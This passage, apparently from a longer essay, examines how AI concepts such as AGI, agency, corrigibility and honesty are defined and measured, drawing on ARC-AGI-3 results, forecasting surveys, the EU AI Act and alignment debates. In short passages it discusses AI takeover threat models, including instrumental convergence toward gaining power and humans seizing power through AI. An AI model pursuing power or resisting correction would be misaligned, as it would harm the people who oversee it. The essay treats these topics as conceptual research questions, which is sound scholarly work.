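The "human" in this formula was the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. In September, ARC Prize instead compared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with the median player who finished each level. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 30, a system that needed 25 would beat the median player but score only (20/25)², or 64 per cent, under the formula.

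"Efficiently" is also ambiguous, because the test counts actions in the game but not computation. Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels, but one full run cost about $26,000. Even if that run had covered all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, it would have cost more than $190 a game, over ten times what ARC Prize paid its human testers.

The largest difference comes from the *harness*, the program that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the system summarises the history when it gets too long. Astra's scores were:

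| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness was holding back the company's earlier models by discarding their reasoning after every action and eventually dropping the oldest moves too. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

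Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that people build for the test but allows general settings that every customer can use, if the company reports them clearly. The difference matters because people can put their own intelligence into a harness. With one hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't. A model with the Provider Adapter still has to work out each new game for itself, so Astra's 99.9 per cent is much better evidence of learning.

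Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other, which counts more of the model's memory as part of the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But a person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only their notes would probably play badly too. Either harness is legitimate, but people have to use the same one when they compare models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

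OpenAI put the 99.9 per cent score in its launch announcement. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss a similar practice, "greenwashing", in which companies publish the environmental measures they do well on and leave out the rest. ARC Prize's decision to publish both scores from now on makes such selective reporting harder, though readers still have to decide which score is relevant to their question.

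ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This fits its definition, since learning a few dozen games is much less than being able to learn any skill. But the definition doesn't specify what score would be enough, and ARC Prize plans a harder test for the next generation of models.

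Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view. At a briefing on Astra on 3 September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch*. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that neither score shows whether Astra meets that definition, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Brockman and ARC Prize could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to call Astra AGI. They might also disagree about the testable question of whether Astra could learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee.

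### How much of a forecast is in the wording?

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

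An occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply, they could presumably replace the surgeon. If so, the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups of researchers. Nearly all of it would then come from how AI Impacts asked the questions.

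The words "task" and "occupation" may not account for all of that. The people who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey can't separate these effects.

Someone could also defend part of the gap by defining a "task" as a piece of work that one can specify and hand over, and arguing that a job requires much more than a series of tasks. That part of the gap would then reflect a belief about work rather than the wording of the questions. AI Impacts could find out how common this belief is by showing both questions to the same people and asking them to explain any difference in their answers. The corresponding dates in its 2022 survey were 2060 and 2164, so the gap had shrunk by 35 years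 by the next survey. Quoting either date alone as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The forecasting site Metaculus also has two questions that people quote as forecasts of AGI. In July 2026, its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general" AI in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. To count as general, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to catch it out, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and follow instructions to assemble a complicated model car.

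The two forecasts are about four years apart, probably mostly because the questions have different requirements. A forecaster can consistently expect one system before the other. Current models already do well on exams and programming, so the model car and the harder conversation test presumably account for much of the delay. Metaculus could check this by asking a third question that leaves out the car. Some of the gap may also come from different people answering each question, since forecasters choose which ones to answer. But a headline writer who calls both events "AGI" can shift its predicted arrival by four years by choosing one question over the other.

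Both questions also require someone to run the tests and announce the results. The conversation test in the first question is modelled on a prize competition that has since ended. A system might therefore have all the required abilities for some time before anyone shows that it meets the definition.

### A definition for regulators

The European Union's AI Act has to state which software it covers, and does so without defining intelligence. Under the Act, an "AI system" runs on machines and operates with some autonomy. It may adapt after its release, but software that never learns after release can still count. It must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

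Most of the difficult cases depend on what "infer" means. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions by fixed rules of thumb, and a program that predicts a price from its past average. The Commission accepts that some traditional statistical methods do infer, but excludes them because they don't go beyond "basic data processing". The Commission seems to have started from the kind of software that the Act ought to regulate and adjusted the concept to fit, which is conceptual engineering.

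As a result, companies can't always tell from the Act alone whether it covers their software. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says that no list could settle every case. But the definition only has to determine which software the Act covers. Most of the heavier duties depend on what the software is for, so a company has few duties for a spam filter that counts as AI, but many for a program that ranks job applicants.

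For the most powerful models, the Act uses a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This seems a good way to use an imperfect measure, because officials can apply it quickly and there is a procedure for models it clearly misclassifies.

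### The contract that dropped AGI

For years, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved it. The programmer Simon Willison has collected their attempts to define it. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could earn the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

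The definition was exact enough for a contract because profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but it had very little to do with AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from a very popular system that could do only a few things, or it might give away a system that could do everything and earn nothing from it.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have given a verdict, as a court does when it decides whether someone acted "reasonably". But the experts would have used their own definitions, so billions of dollars could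 have depended on who was chosen.

The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and it is no longer exclusive. Malik (2026) reported the end of exclusivity in July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, but it was already part of the April terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, and both companies describe them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". There is no longer a panel, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

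A date such as 2032 is easy to check, but it doesn't serve the old clause's purpose. OpenAI had presented that clause as a way to keep its most powerful technology outside ordinary commercial deals. When the companies removed the badly defined word from the contract, they also removed that protection.

### Dirty concepts

The gap between a broad term and a narrow measurement also appears outside AI. *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* summarises a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin about research on *working memory*, the ability to keep a little information in mind while using it, such as a phone number while you dial. Gomez-Lavin argues that papers often introduce working memory in a way that brings in ideas such as agency and the will, and then measure something much more specific. For example, a paper might begin with how people control their thoughts and then report how many digits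 they could repeat.

He calls this "philosophical laundering" and the resulting concepts "dirty" because they hide assumptions. It also damages the science, because if working memory includes the will, it covers almost all of thinking, and researchers can no longer use it as one mechanism among several to explain thinking.

The summary applies this diagnosis to AI alignment, with "agency" as its main example. A general description of AI risk may call a system an agent without saying whether it means the sense used in reinforcement learning, biology or the philosophy of mind. The summary also lists "planning", "deception", "knowledge" and "memory" as terms that may cause the same problem. It gives no count of how often researchers make this mistake, so it is more useful as a warning than as a finding about the field.

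Gomez-Lavin proposes going through a large number of papers and mapping the operational definitions they use for such words, without banning the words or forcing everyone to accept one definition. For "memory" in AI, such a map would separate what a model's weights contain, the notes it writes for itself, and the private reasoning that a harness keeps or discards. Readers could then see that GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories has little to do with the settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

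A commenter on the summary recommends that authors instead write a paragraph saying which implications of a word their argument depends on. This is less work than making a map, and authors can start with their next paper. But neither remedy shows whether two tests with the same label measure the same thing. To find out, researchers have to give both tests to the same systems.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Claude Opus 5's results on two tests that use interactive puzzle games. The model scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private test, it improved far less over Opus 4.8 and only tied with two other models. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when one game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar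 puzzles, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. Until someone explains the difference, it would be safer to report the two results separately than to call either a measure of how well the model learns.

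## Should a theory come before a definition?

Nobody has yet explained why Claude Opus 5 improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 and so little on Witness. One response is to define "learning" more carefully before building another test. Another is to look for a theory of what such models learn, and use it to work out which tests measure the same thing. Researchers disagree in much the same way about "intelligence", "agency" and "alignment".

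### The case for clarity first

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a science of AI needs clear terms before much else. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of rigour. *Conceptual* rigour means using clear and consistent terms. *Epistemic* rigour means establishing results that others can reproduce, predict from and explain. *Operational* rigour means building systems that work reliably. He calls precise terms a prerequisite for later work, for roughly these reasons:

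1. Scientists use their concepts to decide what to explain, what counts as evidence and how to measure progress.
2. Without a reasonably clear idea of intelligence, each group of AI researchers judges systems on its own tasks.
3. Their results then don't add up to a shared body of knowledge.
4. So AI needs a clear notion of intelligence if it is to be a coherent field.

Nguyen doubts that anyone will find a universal definition of intelligence, since one collection already contains about 70. He lists features that people commonly associate with it, such as learning, planning, abstraction and efficiency, and treats each as a matter of degree. Bubeck and his colleagues were considering how many things GPT-4 did well when they called it an early AGI, while LeCun was considering AI systems' poor planning and reasoning when he said they were not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen suggests that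 a separate term for each feature would make such disputes more precise, much as Chalmers's numbered terms do for disputes about "freedom".

The history of the field is a problem for this argument, as Nguyen partly concedes. John McCarthy and three colleagues gave AI its name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they did not try to define intelligence. Nguyen attributes this to their practical aim of getting funding. He accepts that AI has made rapid progress since then without much conceptual clarity. Developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so they need an exact measure but not an exact definition of "intelligence".

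*Scaling laws* are a good example. A network's *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts, such as how often and how confidently it is wrong about the next token. Researchers found that loss falls in a regular way as they use more computing power, roughly as

L = (k/C)^b

where L is the loss at the end of training, C is the amount of computation, and k and b are constants that they estimate from smaller networks. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the loss by 11 per cent and a hundred times would cut it by 21 per cent. A company can therefore estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it. Nobody had to define intelligence to find this law, though the law also doesn't tell anyone which abilities a lower loss will bring.

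In earlier decades, researchers in *symbolic AI* wrote programs that manipulated explicit symbols according to rules. A programmer could trace every step, but the programs performed poorly outside carefully restricted settings. Researchers who turned to large neural networks gave up much of this understanding and got far more capable systems. Nguyen thinks some future approach may change the balance between understanding and capability again. For now, the success of neural networks is good evidence that people can build capable AI without a definition or theory of intelligence.

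Nguyen's argument is more convincing about alignment. He points out that alignment also concerns what a system must not do, and that good test scores can't show whether a system will keep to its intended objective in untested situations. This seems right, but it is at least as much an argument for theory as for definitions. A company could define "harmful action" perfectly and still be unable to predict whether its model would take one. Nguyen himself says that clarifying words cannot determine whether AI systems reason or understand. He makes a good case for doing conceptual work alongside experiments, but a weaker one for finishing it first.

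### How people learned to measure temperature

Scientists alternated between improving their measurements of temperature and improving their theory of it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early investigators faced. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, but checking this requires comparing the mercury's volume with its temperature, which takes a thermometer that is already trusted. The choice of liquid also matters, because mercury and alcohol thermometers marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water will disagree by several degrees in between. Water would be an even worse choice, because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands, so one reading could mean either of two temperatures.

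People got out of the circle gradually. They knew by touch that boiling water is hotter than ice, and they trusted the first instruments because these mostly agreed with touch. They then used the instruments to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second, but a thermometer gives the same reading beside each. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another, which he could do without a theory of heat. Mercury thermometers with different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air.

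Experiments also separated two concepts that people had confused, how hot something is and how much heat it has absorbed. Around 1760, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black realised that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting any warmer. Melting a gram of ice takes about as much heat as warming the resulting water from 0 to 80 degrees Celsius.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, arrived at a definition based on theory between 1848 and 1854. He considered an ideal engine that takes heat Q₁ from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest, Q₂, to a cold body. He defined the temperatures T₁ and T₂ of the two bodies so that

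T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

An ideal engine that takes 1,366 joules from boiling water would pass 1,000 joules to melting ice, so the water's temperature is 1.366 times the ice's. If we also set the difference between them at 100 degrees, the ice must be at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero. This definition doesn't mention mercury, air or any other substance. Physicists had relied on air thermometers to develop the theory, but they could then use the definition to work out how far those thermometers were wrong. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to find a better one.

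Someone who wants definitions first can point out that people made rough measurements of temperature well before they had a theory of it. But the definition physicists kept came out of thermodynamics, about 250 years after the first instruments, which supports starting with theory. The history of temperature is therefore a poor argument for postponing either kind of work.

Intelligence may not be enough like temperature for the same process to succeed. Two objects left in contact end up at the same temperature, whatever they are made of, so different thermometers had a single quantity to measure. People's scores on different intelligence tests correlate fairly well, but nobody knows whether machines' scores will too. If tests designed independently by several groups ranked a wide variety of AI systems in the same order, that would be some evidence of a single quantity. Otherwise researchers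 may need to split the concept, as Black did with heat.

### One example of life

In 2002, the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba used the example of water to argue that a definition can't replace a missing theory. Nitric acid, like water, is a clear liquid that dissolves many things, and alchemists called it *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". A more careful list of features might have excluded the acid, but people needed a chemical theory to learn what water is, as they did with gold. Cleland and Chyba think biologists still lack the theory they need to say what life is.

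NASA has used a well-known definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. This seems to exclude mules, which are alive but usually can't reproduce, and any single animal, since only populations evolve. Definitions based on taking in energy and growing seem to include a candle flame. People can add clauses to deal with each case, but they choose those clauses using what they already know about which things are alive, so the result is of little help in deciding whether something new is alive.

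Cleland and Chyba trace the difficulty to a lack of examples. All known life on Earth has a common ancestor, so biologists can't easily tell whether a shared feature, such as the use of DNA, is necessary for life or an accident of history.

Defining life by a single test could have misled scientists in 1976, when the Viking landers tested the soil of Mars. In one experiment, a lander added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to the soil, and radioactive gas came off, as it would if microbes were eating the nutrients. If scientists had agreed to call anything that did this alive, they would have had to announce that they had found life. But another instrument found no organic molecules that they could confidently trace to Mars, and most of them concluded, from what they knew about chemistry, that unusual reactions in the soil had produced the gas.

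People who study intelligence have a similar shortage of independent examples. Humans, crows and octopuses all descend from one early animal, though their brains evolved separately for most of the time since. LLMs aren't fully independent of us either, because developers trained them on human writing. If a model and a person make the same mistake about Moses and the Ark, it may be a mistake any intelligent system would make, or the model may have learned it from human writing.

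Cleland and Chyba's argument assumes that there is something about life for a theory to discover. If "life" is more like "weed", a word for plants people don't want, biologists could wait forever for such a theory. The engineers who built Viking couldn't wait for one in any case, because they had to put some instrument on the lander. They needed a working criterion, which the argument allows as long as nobody treats it as final. An AI developer who has to decide what to test before a release is in much the same position.

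### Ngo's case for new concepts

Richard Ngo, who compared "intelligence" with "energy" before physicists understood it, would like much more effort to go into theory. Around the beginning of 2026 he argued for this online with a defender of AI strategy research, the work of identifying the biggest risks and opportunities that advanced AI will bring. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of the concepts that strategy researchers use, such as AGI, alignment and the "lock-in" of values, are too vague to support conclusions about an unfamiliar future.
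2. It isn't enough to make a concept exact, because an exact concept can be arbitrary.
3. People reach robust conclusions in fields such as physics and statistics, whose concepts fit together to explain and predict, and have survived many kinds of test.
4. So researchers should do the kind of work that has produced such concepts before, such as inventing a framework like probability theory or starting a new empirical science.

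His example of vagueness is the question of whether the values that rule the future will be locked in. He thinks the outcome will more likely than not be such an odd case of yes or no that the question turns out to mean too little.

His example of exact but arbitrary concepts is personality tests. It is easy to score people on many scales, but hard to connect most of the scores with anything else we know about how people think. He thinks the same of the percentiles in DeepMind's levels of AGI. This is Carnap's demand that concepts be fruitful, and so far no empirical law seems to mention the 90th percentile. But that could change if, say, companies regularly replaced workers soon after a system passed it. Arbitrary concepts are also sometimes good enough, as with the computation threshold in the EU's AI Act.

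Ngo's example of robustness is Newtonian mechanics. Einstein changed the concepts of space and time it was built on, yet almost none of its practical conclusions changed. This is a good reason to want similarly robust concepts for AI, though it doesn't show that anyone can find them.

Ngo also offers some evidence from AI safety. The original case that AI might take over has had a large influence, and it came with many linked concepts. These include the orthogonality thesis and *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals can lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining power. Bostrom's simulation argument suggests that we may be living in a computer simulation. It would be very important if it were right, but Ngo thinks it has changed little because it gave people almost no new concepts to work with.

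Two cases can't establish much, and people can do something about AI but very little about being in a simulation. The other researcher similarly suggested that the simulation argument may have had little practical effect because of its subject matter, not the concept. Causation could also run the other way, since a topic that attracts hundreds of researchers soon acquires a large vocabulary.

### Can people act on ordinary words?

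The other researcher replied that one can explain the risk of a takeover without any new concepts: AI will be much smarter than people and will want different things, so it will want to take power from us. The researcher agreed that concepts such as instrumental convergence help with technical work to prevent this, but saw that work as separate from noticing the danger.

This is a fair account of how people can notice a danger. But "smarter" and "want" are two of the words that cause the most trouble in arguments about AI, and someone who relies on them could easily assume that any system trained on reward will want reward. Ordinary words seem good enough to show that a question deserves attention, but much less useful for estimating the answer. Ngo separates these two tasks less sharply. He thinks anyone who had the concepts for a truly robust case that AI is likely to destroy us would already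 be most of the way to solving alignment.

The researcher also thought Ngo was too quick to assume that unusual cases will matter most. Ngo had asked whether humans would be extinct if they had all become software, or had changed their genes enough to become a different species. The researcher replied that in most of the traditional stories about AI risk, everyone simply dies. Ngo answered that he had only said the unclear cases might matter most, and that he wanted to show that even a concept that seems solid has gaps.

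They had a more practical disagreement about the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power. Ngo expects it to be very unclear how far the AIs in such a case are responsible. The other researcher thinks two clear cases are both plausible. In one, a successfully aligned AI does what a few ambitious people tell it. In the other, only the AI wants a takeover. Distinguishing them is useful because limits on what a company's executives may order could help in the first case but wouldn't make a misaligned model any safer. Ngo conceded that he hadn't yet argued fully for his view. A distinction can be worth drawing even if many real cases turn out to be mixed, as doctors find with physical and psychological causes of pain.

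Finally, the researcher argued that action requires much less certainty than Ngo wants. Someone may need a deep theory to justify being 90 per cent sure of a catastrophe, but would take precautions at a far lower probability. Ngo replies that well-intentioned actions can make things worse. He believes that the AI-safety movement has considerably sped up the development of AI, and that hardly anyone is working out how to avoid more mistakes of this kind. Knowing that the danger is large enough to act on is therefore not much use without knowing which actions reduce it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a new policy has a 60 per cent chance of lowering it to 8 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it to 13 per cent. The expected risk with the policy is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10 per cent, the same as without it.

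But better concepts may not provide that knowledge either. The other researcher suspects that politics is too chaotic to predict what a campaign will lead to. Ngo replied that the movements of the planets also looked arbitrary until Kepler found the laws behind them. Meteorology shows that both could be right. Scientists know the equations that govern the atmosphere well, but can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town a month from now. They can use their theory to estimate roughly how far ahead a forecast is worth making, while people who plan AI policy have nothing comparable.

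### Probabilities for vague statements

If Ngo is right about vague concepts, forecasts that use them also have a problem. *Bayesian* reasoning gives each statement a probability of being true and revises it as evidence comes in. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo (2024) objects to the assumption that every such statement is simply true or false. For example, a friend might say that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, without having thought about whether people who had become software would count as human. Ngo holds that there is no fact about what the friend's statement implies if people do become software. He concludes that statements can have degrees of truth, and that we should reason in terms of whole models instead of single propositions.

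One reply is that categories have fuzzy boundaries, but truth does not. A forecaster can give a probability to each outcome, and then ask how likely people are to use the word "extinct" for it. With invented figures:

| Outcome in 100 years | Probability | Speakers who would call it extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has died | 3% | 100% |
| Everyone has become software | 4% | 50% |
| Our descendants are a different species | 5% | 20% |

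The probability of extinction is 3 per cent on the narrowest meaning and 12 per cent on the widest. The chance that a randomly chosen speaker would call the outcome extinction is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 per cent. This calculation uses only ordinary probabilities, and someone who cares about the outcomes themselves can ignore the last column. So the example doesn't show that anyone needs degrees of truth. Ngo later wrote that most formal theories of degrees of truth seem useless to him, and that his main point was about models.

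That point is harder to answer. Newton's mechanics is false if we take it as one long statement, since it gives slightly wrong results at any speed. A Bayesian who knows this must give it a probability of zero, which doesn't help an engineer decide whether it is accurate enough for a bridge. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that some uncertainty about a category can remain however much data one has, and that ordinary probability can still represent it. A Bayesian can also give a high probability to the statement that Newton's mechanics is accurate to within one part in a million for bridges. This solves the engineer's problem, but only because somebody already knows which error to ask about.

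People who make forecasts about AI often lack that kind of knowledge. The table lists only outcomes that someone can describe today. A person listing possible futures for transport in 1850 might have included faster horses and better trains but left out aircraft. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Ngo says that people who follow AI change their understanding of the path to AGI as well as their expected dates. If so, a published forecast may change partly because the forecasters have changed their idea of what they are forecasting. They could check this by recording, each time they give a date, what they expect an AGI to be able to do.

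### Is agency like physics or like biology?

Ngo assumes that there are better concepts to find. People in AI safety who share this assumption often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until mathematicians have done more work. *We are confused about agency*, an essay that researchers discussed online in 2026, disputes the phrase. Its author, who does this kind of mathematical research, says that people use it partly to show that they belong to a group, and is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description.

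The essayist's reason is that economists, statisticians and computer scientists already share many powerful ideas about agents. One is *expected utility*. For each action, an agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds these up, then takes the action with the highest total. The essayist compares agency with life, which has general principles such as evolution but also many mechanisms that no single equation describes. Agency may be complicated in the same way, even if researchers already have the basic concepts.

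One critic answered that expected utility has anomalies that point to a better theory. Physicists before Einstein, the critic argued, could make excellent predictions with their concepts of space and time, but would have been wrong to conclude that those concepts were sound. The essayist replied that Einstein was responding to a specific problem, which was that the speed of light is the same for observers moving at different speeds. The essayist added that most scientific progress, at least outside physics, doesn't consist of replacing one elegant theory with another.

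They disagree most about whether there is a clean theory of *bounded* agents, those with limited time and memory. Expected utility works well for an ideal agent that can do any calculation instantly. A driver choosing between two routes has to decide how long to think, since five minutes of comparing maps may save only two minutes on the road. But working out how long to think also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out. Researchers have many useful rules for when to stop thinking, but the essayist doesn't expect an elegant theory that covers them all.

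Another participant pointed out that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds get looser. Relativity is related to Newton's mechanics in this way. For the passenger who walks at 5 kilometres an hour through a train going at 100, Newton's theory gives a speed of exactly 105 relative to the track, while Einstein's gives

(100 + 5) / (1 + 100 × 5/c²)

where c, the speed of light, is about a billion kilometres an hour. The two answers differ by less than a trillionth of a kilometre an hour. This is a useful test for any proposed theory of bounded agents. But as the essayist said, it shows only what a clean theory would have to be like, and not that there is one.

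The comparison with biology didn't settle the matter either. A second critic granted that it might be the best one available, but asked what biologists understood before Darwin. They had an enormous literature and, thanks to Linnaeus, a system for classifying species. A biologist then might have said the field was no longer confused, without knowing how much was still missing. Even in 1900, biologists knew nothing about how networks of genes switch one another on and off. The essayist thought present knowledge of agency is probably more unified than biology was in 1800, but wasn't sure.

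The critic's standard is too demanding, because nearly every science lacks some concept that its successors will find essential. A better test is whether the lack prevents people from doing something they need to do. Edward Jenner could vaccinate people against smallpox in 1796 without knowing that germs cause disease, because milkmaids had already shown that cowpox gave protection. But he had no method for making a vaccine against cholera. A commenter on the essay defined confusion in this practical way. A nuclear engineer can predict how much power and radiation a new plant will produce, but nobody can design an agent whose properties are as predictable, so the commenter described themselves as confused. The essayist didn't object, but thought "confused about agency" was an imprecise way to put it.

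The essayist would rather work on narrower problems, such as how to read what a system has learned, and *corrigibility*, a system's tendency to let people correct it. The essayist thinks achieving safe AI is a bit like landing on the moon, in that it may require new science, but people should choose that science by looking at the obstacles they face. One opponent replied that AI safety researchers have got about as far as the equivalent of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, so most of the science is still to come.

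The second critic doubts that anyone can study corrigibility separately, because an advanced AI might change itself, and researchers would need a general understanding of minds to know whether it would stay willing to be corrected. The essayist thinks it is enough to understand one kind of agent, just as programmers can write a program and prove it correct even though nobody can check every possible program. That is a good point about software that people design, but developers train neural networks instead of writing them, so they are closer to someone checking a stranger's program. The essayist's approach may depend on whether developers can go back to designing systems, or at least learn to train ones that are easier to check.

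The essay belongs to a series, *Meta-theory of rationality*, which asks when a theory of rationality is useful for building agents, describing them or becoming a better one. A theory can easily be useful for one of these purposes but not another. Aerodynamics helps people build aircraft, but a bird doesn't need it to fly. Similarly, the theory behind an AI system might not help people predict what the system will do after a year of learning.

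### Starting from the words we have

According to *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), the only promising way to begin a new theory of agency is with ideas in ordinary language that rest on intuition. One of the essay's examples is corrigibility. People want an AI that believes it may be flawed, including in how it judges its own flaws, and therefore welcomes correction. We more or less know what this would be like, but a utility function, the usual mathematical tool, captures only some of it.

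The essay describes three unsatisfactory ways to proceed. Researchers can keep using the word loosely, replace it with something exact that leaves out part of the idea, or do without it. An invented dialogue about honesty illustrates the second. One speaker plans to make AI safe by making it honest, so that people can ask what its plans would lead to. He proposes training a second program to read facts out of the AI's internal activity. The other speaker objects that people can train such a program only on facts they can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, whereas the important questions will be about ideas new to them. The proposal also leaves out what made honesty attractive, which is that an honest person's statements come from the same beliefs that guide their actions.

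The probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B is close to what the first speaker plans, and they could train it only because they knew which of the statements they used were true. So the objection is right that what the probe measures differs from what people want from honesty, but better probes might still narrow the gap.

Avoiding a troublesome word may only hide the problem. If researchers stop talking about what an AI wants but still rely on it to choose actions for their results, they need to know what determines which results it aims for. They would have to reinvent much of the concept of wanting under another name, and would probably do it badly.

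The essay itself proposes analysing all the relevant concepts together, because each depends on the others. For example, explaining corrigibility requires "flaw", "self" and "trying", which are just as unclear. This approach resembles *hermeneutics*, the study of interpretation, in which a reader understands each part of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. The essay lists 104 words to start with, from "agency" to "subagent". These form 5,356 pairs, and spending an hour on how each pair is related would take more than two and a half years of full-time work. The author calls the plan the obvious thing to try but doesn't claim it would work.

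The plan also has no equivalent of a thermometer. Its author would judge new concepts by whether they help people build an aligned AI, and nobody can apply that test until very late. The first speaker in the dialogue suggested starting with concrete experiments and clarifying the concepts along the way, much like Chang's iteration. The reply was that he would lose sight of his original goal without noticing. That can happen, but the original idea may also have been wrong. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and people who insisted that temperature must match this feeling would have rejected the thermometer. Researchers could guard against both mistakes by writing down what they want from honesty before the experiments and checking regularly how much of it their methods provide.

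### Doubts about a general theory of mind

Some people expect neither careful definitions nor more research to produce a general theory of mind. This doubt owes a lot to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He pointed out that chess, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall are all games, though no single feature makes them games. They have overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. A theory of what all games have in common would therefore have nothing to describe, and words such as "thinking" may be similar.

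Wittgenstein also had an argument about "understanding". A pupil watches a teacher write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says, "Now I can go on!" The pupil may have thought of a formula, such as n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just recognised the series and felt relieved. Any of these could happen when someone understands, but a pupil could also think of the formula without knowing how to use it. Wittgenstein concluded that understanding isn't a process behind such events that someone could discover. We say that the pupil understands because of the circumstances, including what the pupil can go on to do.

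If he was right, researchers who look inside an LLM for the mechanism of understanding won't find it. But they can still find out which mechanism produces 41 as the next number and whether it would work for other series. Beckmann and Queloz give similar advice, though they do offer a general account of understanding.

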